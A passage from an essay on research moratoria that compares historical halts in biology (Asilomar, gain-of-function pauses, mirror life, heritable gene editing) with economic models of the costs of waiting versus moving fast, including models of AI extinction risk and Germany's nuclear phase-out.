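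Unlike the moratorium, the rules are known to have been broken. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and the violation became public that autumn. It did no harm, but it happened as soon as a valuable product seemed possible.

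### The moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. They took their worries to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarreled with the university. After two crowded hearings, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1976 to stop all P3 and P4 work for three months. Both universities complied, and the council later extended the halt.

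The city appointed eight residents to review the danger. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer and a physician. None of the eight worked with recombinant DNA. They spent about 100 hours on the question and had scientists from both sides argue before them in a mock trial. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with additions such as monitoring laboratory workers' health and testing the bacteria for unexpected resistance to antibiotics. They also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks unless informed citizens were willing to accept them.

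The council turned most of these recommendations into an ordinance on 7 February 1977, the first American law on recombinant DNA, and the moratorium ended after seven months.

The residents' work mattered because it gave the laboratories' neighbors reason to trust the precautions, although it produced no new knowledge about bacteria. Opposition in the city faded. Within a few years biotechnology companies were moving to Cambridge, partly because its rules were already settled. This is evidence against the fear that a halt always grows into a ban, although the residents might have reached the same result without a halt.

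### Why NIH relaxed the rules

Most of the evidence that recombinant DNA was safer than people had feared arrived between 1977 and 1980.

In June 1977 about 50 experts on infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They reviewed experiments in which volunteers had swallowed K-12 and the bacteria had died out within days. They concluded that adding foreign genes was unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because a bacterium needs many traits working together to cause disease and spread. In January 1978 virologists at a meeting in Ascot, England, concluded that cloning viral DNA in K-12 was usually no more dangerous than handling the virus itself.

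Basic research also helped. In 1977 biologists discovered that stretches of apparently meaningless DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit these stretches out, so they were less likely than biologists had thought to make a dangerous animal protein by accident. Stanley Cohen, another signer of the Berg letter, reported evidence that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside living cells, so some of the supposedly new combinations had probably occurred in nature.

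NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test with their colleagues and published the results in March 1979. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli* inside a P4 laboratory. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, then checked whether the mice had caught the virus. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA caused no infections. Some preparations with two joined copies did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

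Writing in *Nature*, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected that the infections deserved more attention. They were right that testing one virus in one strain of bacteria could not answer every question. But several lines of evidence supported the same conclusion, and NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in 1980. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory practice. From 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

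The Berg committee had asked everyone to defer Type 2 experiments, which included putting polyoma DNA into bacteria. Scientists got their best evidence about the danger by doing that experiment once they had a secure laboratory. This supports Wildavsky's claim that people learn about hazards through trials. It also supports the case for a short halt, because the P4 laboratory, the weakened strain and the rules for using them did not exist in 1974.

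NIH kept the guidelines for half a century. In August 2026 it proposed to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) also promised fewer administrative requirements for low-risk research. Under the draft (NIH, 2026), institutions would have to report any incident in a high-containment laboratory, even a possible exposure.

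### What the scientists left off the agenda

The organizers of Asilomar limited the conference to the risk of accidents. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, though participants knew the technique might lead to both. Berg later defended the choice, saying that the scientists had only four days and would never have agreed on anything broader. That is probably true, but accidents were only one way the technique could cause a catastrophe.

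Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the recombinant DNA moratorium. They had most of the relevant knowledge, but they also had careers to pursue, and people living near a laboratory would share the danger. Cambridge gave the public some of the role Kennedy wanted, and in 1978 the government added more members from outside science to the committee that advised NIH on the guidelines.

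*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the meeting a watershed in regulation but says its wider meaning is controversial. Admirers say the scientists acted responsibly before anyone forced them to, while critics say they acted early enough to keep Congress out. Both can be right. Several bills to regulate the research failed in Congress in the late 1970s, partly because scientists lobbied against them and could point to the guidelines.

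### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Virologists do it to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and cause a pandemic.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary moratorium in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year, until several governments had set conditions for resuming the work.

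The US government imposed its own halt on 17 October 2014, after its laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route. It asked researchers who were already funded to pause this work voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural strains, and agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

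The pause initially stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of NIH. The agency later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The rule was meant for dangerous experiments, but it also covered some MERS researchers who were adapting the virus to mice so that they could test treatments. Exemptions let officials correct such mistakes quickly, but they also left only 11 of the original projects paused.

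The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered a report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. The analysts found that only some of the possible alterations would make an escaped strain more likely than the natural strain to cause a pandemic, or make the resulting pandemic more severe. They could not reliably estimate the chance of an escape because laboratories had published too little about human error. They mostly estimated how much worse an altered strain would be than a natural one, and they described the benefits without quantifying them.

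The most important number was therefore almost as uncertain after the three-year pause as before it. The pause led officials to request the study but did not produce the missing data on laboratory accidents, which someone could have collected without a pause.

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a review framework. A panel would examine proposals to enhance potential pandemic viruses and ask, among other things, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The framework amounted to case-by-case licensing for federally funded research. The panel met in private, kept its members' names secret and reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years. Critics said the government had replaced the pause with a review it seldom used.

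### A broader suspension since 2025

In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a more demanding policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write it.

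The new suspension was much broader than the one in 2014. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus, and listed seven outcomes that could make an experiment dangerous, such as a microbe becoming resistant to useful drugs. The order allowed exceptions, but NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would not accept requests for them.

The suspensions affected tuberculosis researchers most. Treatment Action Group (2025), an organization that campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Many of the scientists were using standard techniques to look for the genes that make the bacterium resistant to drugs. Citing the *Washington Post*, the group reported that a senior NIH official had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the suspensions after the agency's reviewers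 had judged them safe. The group has an interest in the funding, but its complaint about the definition is fair, because the measure was meant to prevent sudden catastrophes and tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, 441 days after the order. It bars agencies from funding research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. Work that only might produce one of the seven outcomes needs a recommendation from a new independent board, which must establish that the work will not meet that definition. The policy covers designing organisms on computers only if someone plans to make them or if a foreign country or institution on a government list of concerns is involved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

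The moratorium became a ban for one category of research and a licensing system for another. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the ban the first explicit prohibition of such research. But the suspension did not end, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps paused projects on hold until agencies have published detailed guidance and set up the board. One passage of the policy required the guidance within 120 days, by 17 November 2026, but another gives agencies 180 days. In September, 40 projects were still waiting, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy.

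Even some scientists who wanted stricter rules disliked the policy. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for such rules, said it could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomed it, partly because it makes scientists responsible for judging their own experiments and does not rely on a list of germs that would soon be out of date.

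The government can stop only work it funds, so a company that takes no federal money may continue. The policy states that only a statute could cover everyone. The law firm Jones Day (2026) repeated that point in a summary published on 17 November.

Berg's committee tied the end of its moratorium to knowledge of the hazard, whereas the 2025 suspension ends when officials complete the paperwork. The 2025 order did not commission any study of the risk, and researchers whose work is on hold cannot shorten the wait by showing that their work is safe.

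### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made some of the parts, and a few laboratories had set out to build a whole mirror cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Mirror bacteria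 would find less food they could use, but the scientists thought a sturdy strain might still spread through people, animals and plants.

Several of the scientists who warned against creating mirror life had wanted to create it themselves and changed their minds while studying the danger. Their warning is more credible because they were giving up a goal of their own. The scientists did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

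Scientists discussed mirror life in 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar and at further conferences in Europe. Most came to agree with the warning. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that John Glass, who works on synthetic cells, said "pretty much everyone" considered mirror life a very bad idea. Scientists have found it much harder to agree on which steps toward a mirror cell to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

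A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. As of September no government had banned creating them by law, according to Huxiu, and scientists still disagreed about a ban. British scientific advisers had pointed out that a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system but be bad at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

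In 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life. Its researchers argue that governments cannot wait and adapt, because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes their plan, which starts with an understanding between the United States and China. The researchers expect that some people may still try to create mirror life because they doubt the warnings, trust their own precautions or want a weapon.

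Mirror life is close to the best case for a moratorium. The possible harm has no obvious limit, a halt gives up little because the useful molecules remain legal, and no company depends on the product. There is also time, as Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years. But two years of compliance with scientists' request not to create mirror life prove very little, because nobody can create it yet.

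### Halts that people broke

The worst known violation was of a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors to check compliance.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. While some Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, others were planning to use the new genetics for weapons. Defectors later described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax bacteria. This work was a deliberate version of the Type 1 experiments that Berg's committee had asked scientists worldwide to defer.

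In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons program went on for another decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its size. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

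The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, so the treaty did little to protect governments that complied and gave suspicious governments an excuse to violate it.

In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to alter the genes of a future child until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, violated this standard with a small team. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to protect them from HIV, although doctors had simpler ways to prevent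 infection. The edits did not exactly match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and nobody knew what effects they would have.

Chinese guidelines already forbade pregnancies from edited embryos, and investigators found that He Jiankui had used a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, but none had publicly warned of it. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

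He Jiankui claimed to have followed published criteria for heritable genome editing. In 2017 the US National Academies had concluded that trials might one day be permissible if they met strict conditions, and he treated this as encouragement. Exit conditions are easy to read this way when no one has the authority to judge whether they have been met. The condition set by Berg's committee was nearly as vague, but the committee also named the meeting that would decide.

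In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called on governments to adopt a formal moratorium on altering future children's genes. They wanted governments to commit publicly because they no longer thought scientists' promises were enough.

He Jiankui's violation came to light quickly because he wanted credit for it, while the managers of the Soviet program kept it largely hidden for some fifteen years. A halt that relies on scientists' desire to publish is therefore much weaker against a government, or a company that keeps its results secret.

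### Comparing the cases

| Halt | Duration | Exit condition | Compliance | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or ways to stop the spread | No known violation | Containment rules |
| Cambridge | July 1976 to February 1977 | Three months, later extended for the citizens' review | No known violation | City ordinance |
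| Bird flu | January 2012 to January 2013 | 60 days at first, then until governments had set conditions | No known violation | Funding conditions |
| Gain-of-function pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | A new federal policy | Held for federal funding; 10 of 21 projects exempt | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function suspension | Since May 2025 | Agency guidance and a review board | About 40 projects still paused in September 2026 | Funding ban and case-by-case review, once the guidance and board are in place |
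| Mirror life | Since December 2024 | Convincing evidence of safety | No known attempt to complete an organism | Still in place |
| Editing future children's genes | Since December 2015 | Safety and broad agreement in society | Broken by 2018 | Still in place, with criminal penalties in China |
| Biological weapons | Since March 1975 | None, because it is a ban | The Soviet Union broke it for years | Still in place |

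Rules replaced all four halts that have ended, which counts against the idea that a moratorium always becomes permanent. But the people who set a deadline tended to miss it. Cambridge's three-month halt lasted seven months, the flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and officials took more than 420 days to produce the 2026 policy, which was due in 120. Berg's committee met its deadline, perhaps because its members wanted to get back to work.

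Four halts ended without a known violation, but four cases are too few to show that violations are rare. If people broke one in three such halts, all four would still hold about 20% of the time. The cases are also not a random sample. Historians write about Asilomar because it seemed to work and about He Jiankui because he caused a scandal, while a halt that scientists quietly ignored may have left no record. Violations can also stay secret, so there may have been more than are known.

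Nearly all of these cases come from biology. Other halts, such as Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops, California's moratorium on new reactors and Germany's exit from nuclear power, depended more on courts and elections. The AI companies that paused some of their work in 2026 acted mostly on their own.

No case shows that a halt prevented a catastrophe. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared, so the world would probably have been fine without the moratorium, and the case can't show how well a halt protects people from a dangerous technology. They could not have known this in 1974, and their decision may still have been right.

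The cases suggest that scientists and funders can stop a narrow class of research for months or a few years if few laboratories can do it and they all depend on the same funding or a shared reputation. A halt on a valuable technology would have to restrain rich companies and rival governments, perhaps for decades. The closest precedent for such a halt is the ban on biological weapons, which one of its sponsors secretly violated from the start.

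## What waiting costs and what haste costs

During a halt, people forgo any benefits the technology would have brought, while moving ahead too soon exposes them to any harm they could have avoided by waiting until they knew more. Economists have compared these losses since the 1970s, and much of their answer depends on how people learn more.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a technology would bring a society benefits worth 12 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, adopting it in either period causes an irreversible loss of 200.

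| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 12 + 12 − (10% × 200) | 4 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 90% × 12 | 10.8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | Adopting late would be worth 12 − 20 = −8, so society never adopts | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice if research will reveal the truth about the hazard in the meantime, and it is still better than adopting now if the research has at least a 37% chance of success. Below that, adopting now is better.

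Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which dealt with decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. They showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will understate the case for waiting, even if the planner cares only about average outcomes. Economists call the amount left out quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 10.8, the difference between waiting with and without learning.

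Option value can't be negative, but it doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused the value of learning with the total advantage of waiting. If the chance of danger in the example were 5%, adopting now would be worth 14 and waiting to learn the truth only 11.4. The two choices would be worth the same if the chance were about 6.4%. Waiting is also pointless unless what people learn could change their decision. If the loss were 10 instead of 200, even the dangerous version would be worth adopting, so they would gain nothing by waiting to find out.

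Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead with development. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil is under the seabed. If learning is dependent, a complete halt produces no information, which strengthens the case for going ahead at least on a small scale.

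A pilot project can be almost as good as waiting and learning. Suppose society runs the technology at 5% of full size in the first period, which brings 5% of the benefit, risks 5% of the loss and reveals whether the technology is dangerous. The pilot is worth 0.6 − 1 + 10.8 = 10.4. But if a pilot could cause the full loss of 200, it would be worth −7.4, and society would do better never to start.

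Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions. In biology, the recombinant DNA tests were dependent learning, but officials could have collected data on laboratory accidents during a halt, which would have been independent learning.

A halt can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as hard to recover as the benefits it gives up. If a country closes its reactors and its nuclear engineers retire, it may be unable to reverse the decision ten years later, even if new evidence is reassuring.

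### When better science justifies more caution now

Many harms build up gradually as people keep using a substance that may turn out to be toxic. If scientists are about to learn much more about it, people might use less until the results are in, or carry on and cut back later if the results are bad.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models this choice over two periods. People consume a product in both periods, and the damage depends on how much has accumulated by the end. Between the periods, researchers learn more about how toxic it is. The paper compares two societies that face the same danger at the start but expect different amounts of scientific progress.

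The prospect of better science has two opposite effects on how much people should use a risky technology today. They will make better decisions later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, using the technology a lot if the news is good and very little if it is bad. This makes their future more variable, and cautious people prepare for a variable future by using less of it now.

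Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists measure prudence by how much more people save when their future becomes less certain, and risk aversion by how much they dislike a gamble. Gollier and colleagues found that expected scientific progress justifies more precaution today only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion. That condition is enough for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, but not for all risks.

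In the formulas economists use most often, a single number, relative risk aversion, describes how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. At 1, every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, while above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Gollier and colleagues' condition holds only when the number is below 1. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't show whether people meet the condition.

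Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. If people cannot remove a toxic substance once it accumulates, they have a further reason to use less of it early on. In a numerical example with risk aversion of 0.5, more informative research lowered the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could undo the accumulation, and to less than 2 when they could not. With risk aversion of 2, better information and irreversibility had opposite effects, and the result depended on how much people expected to learn.

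In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich concluded that the advice to keep options open under uncertainty has a weak economic basis because of these other effects. Supporters of a moratorium therefore have to show that going ahead would close off choices people would want later, as well as that scientists will soon know more.

### Why a faster technology might call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents a model of this kind for general-purpose technologies such as generative AI. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more the technology has improved by then.

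As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. The chance that it is dangerous then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should adopt the technology early, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

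With these numbers, the best path is very slow. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The more promising technology should spread more slowly because its possible damage also grows faster. Starting a few years late also loses a smaller share of its benefits, since most of them lie far in the future.

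Private firms will adopt the technology too quickly if they don't have to pay for all the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector would solve this in theory, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. A single tax for all sectors is simpler, but it can't change which sectors adopt first.

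The government could instead ban the technology in the sectors where it might do the most harm until the danger looks small enough, and leave the other sectors alone. Acemoglu and Lensman call this moratorium on certain uses a regulatory sandbox. They prove that some version of it is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector ignore part of the damage.

The model assumes that people become more confident in the technology's safety at the same rate whether every sector uses it or almost none does, so adopting it slowly does not delay learning. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might speed up learning. A decade without disasters is much weaker evidence of safety if hardly anyone was using the technology. They also leave out safety rules that would prevent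 misuse, and say that such rules could make faster adoption the better choice. The model therefore supports going slowly compared with unregulated adoption, but it does not compare a halt with good regulation.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first example, he assumed that AI would raise incomes by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He acknowledges that he made up the 1% figure.

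As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption. Jones estimates that a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should stop using it when that multiple reaches ten. If relative risk aversion is 1, the multiple rises slowly, and they should continue for 40 years, until incomes are 55 times higher, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

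If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the multiple at which people should stop using AI falls to five. The multiple is already six, so they shouldn't use AI at all, even with risk aversion of 1.

In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. In two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

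| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When risk aversion is above 1, the satisfaction people can get from consumption has a limit, so even unlimited wealth adds little to what fast growth would already have given them. At 1 or below there is no such limit, and under the model, it is optimal to accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and prefers values above 1.

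Longer lives don't run into that limit, because someone who already has everything money can buy still gains from another hundred years of life. People in the model therefore accept a much larger risk to get them. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Supporters of a halt could object that the two are not so similar, and Jones concedes that many people see extinction as worse and would accept less risk.

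Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the extinction risk a society should accept. For a society with risk aversion of 2 that is offered unlimited consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Both results come from adding up welfare across all generations, a calculation that someone who accepts Hans Jonas's duty not to gamble with humanity would reject from the start.

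The same risk aversion makes people more cautious in Jones's model but less cautious in Gollier and colleagues' model. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, people should refuse most gambles with extinction, but the prospect of better science is no reason to hold back sooner unless the harm is irreversible. The models don't contradict each other, because they deal with different dangers. But a moratorium supporter who relies on both has to explain why irreversibility outweighs the other effects, which is at least easy to argue for extinction.

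Jones compares using AI with never using it, and mentions only at the end that waiting until the risk is lower might be best. In his second model, a society with risk aversion of 2 should refuse 10% growth at a 10% risk of extinction but accept it at 2%, so a pause that reduced the risk that far would change the decision. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post by Tom Houlden, added pauses to the model. A correction in August 2025 reported that an error in the original code had hidden cases where some pause is the best choice.

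In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a wider set of futures, from extinction to general abundance. They find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing the most powerful systems.

### Whether slowing down lowers the total risk

All these models assume that a society is fairly safe while it waits. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a world that already has nuclear weapons and genetic engineering runs some risk of destroying itself every year. If technology stopped where it is, that risk would continue until a catastrophe happened.

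They distinguish between state risk, which comes from having a technology, and transition risk, which comes from developing one. If all the danger is state risk, a society should pass through the dangerous stages quickly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at today's level of technology is 0.1% a year. Staying at that level for an extra ten years adds about one percentage point to the total risk, and the dangers of the next stage are still to come. In one of their illustrations, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ahead by ten years of technological development raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

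This assumes that later technology will be safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect it. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs the income. As it grows richer, it needs extra income less and has more to lose, so it will pay more for safety. Under good policy, the danger therefore rises and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period closer.

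Transition risk gives a different result. If each new technology is like a turn at Russian roulette, the total risk depends on how many turns people take, not how quickly they take them, so slowing down doesn't help unless they eventually stop. Slowing down does reduce the total risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another, for instance because inspectors can't keep up. But it can increase the total risk when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are working, while protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

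Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to stricter rules. They assume that governments choose the best policy, and accept that slowing down could help if policy failed badly enough for long enough. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

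Their argument is about technology as a whole, so it counts less against a moratorium on a single technology. They note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering germs may reduce the danger more than changing the speed of all research. A halt on mirror life would barely affect growth, but a long halt on frontier AI might slow it a great deal if AI turned out to speed up most other research.

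A halt can also lower the total risk if people use the time well. Suppose a ten-year halt adds one percentage point of risk from other dangers, but safety research during the halt reduces a later danger from 10% to 8%. The halt then lowers the total risk by about one point. If the research needs the systems that the halt forbids, the later danger stays at 10% and the halt raises the total risk by about one point.

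Critics made related points in online discussions of earlier drafts. One commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that the argument still works when a society is fairly safe now but faces very high danger ahead, as it might with human-level AI, and suggested spending more on safety without changing the rate of growth. Another, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that governments build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This second objection is serious because growth is expected to lead to a safer future only if rich societies choose safety. If rivalry prevents that choice, growth may give them more dangerous weapons without making them more careful.

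### What closing Germany's reactors cost

The models use invented numbers for the cost of waiting. Researchers have measured it in a few real cases, and Germany's nuclear exit is the best studied. After Fukushima, the government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, first circulated in 2019. They used hourly records to train a model that predicts how much each remaining power plant produces under different conditions. Then they added the closed reactors' output back into the model to see which plants would have run less. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, based on the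 number of people exposed and existing research on how pollution affects death rates.

The 2019 working paper "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by additional air pollution. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but still found that the costs exceeded any reasonable estimate of the benefits.

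That conclusion depends on how likely and how costly an accident would have been. By 2017 Germany had closed ten reactors. If each had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the ten together would have had one about every 1,000 years. The closures cost $12 billion a year, so they would have broken even only if that disaster cost $12 trillion. The insurers estimated one serious incident in 400 years of reactor operation, which would mean one every 40 years for the ten. The closures would then have broken even at $480 billion per incident, or €120 billion at the bottom of the later range. Fukushima may have cost that much, but most serious incidents cost far less, so the closures probably did more harm than good even on fairly pessimistic assumptions.

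The number of deaths is also an estimate, since nobody can identify the people who died because of the closures. Air pollution mostly shortens the lives of people who are already old or ill, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths usually gives a lower cost. Some of the climate damage may also have been offset, because power plants in the European Union share a cap on carbon emissions, and higher emissions in Germany could leave fewer permits for others.

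Wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank, as defenders of the nuclear exit point out, but if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead. The defenders have a better argument if the exit persuaded voters to pay for renewable energy, because without it some of those plants might never have been built. A model of hourly power production can't test whether the exit had that effect on voters.

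Germany closed nuclear plants that were already running, so it gave up known benefits at once. A society that halts a technology nobody uses yet gives up less at first, but the loss is harder to measure because researchers have to guess how well the technology would have worked.

### The disputed cost of delaying Golden Rice

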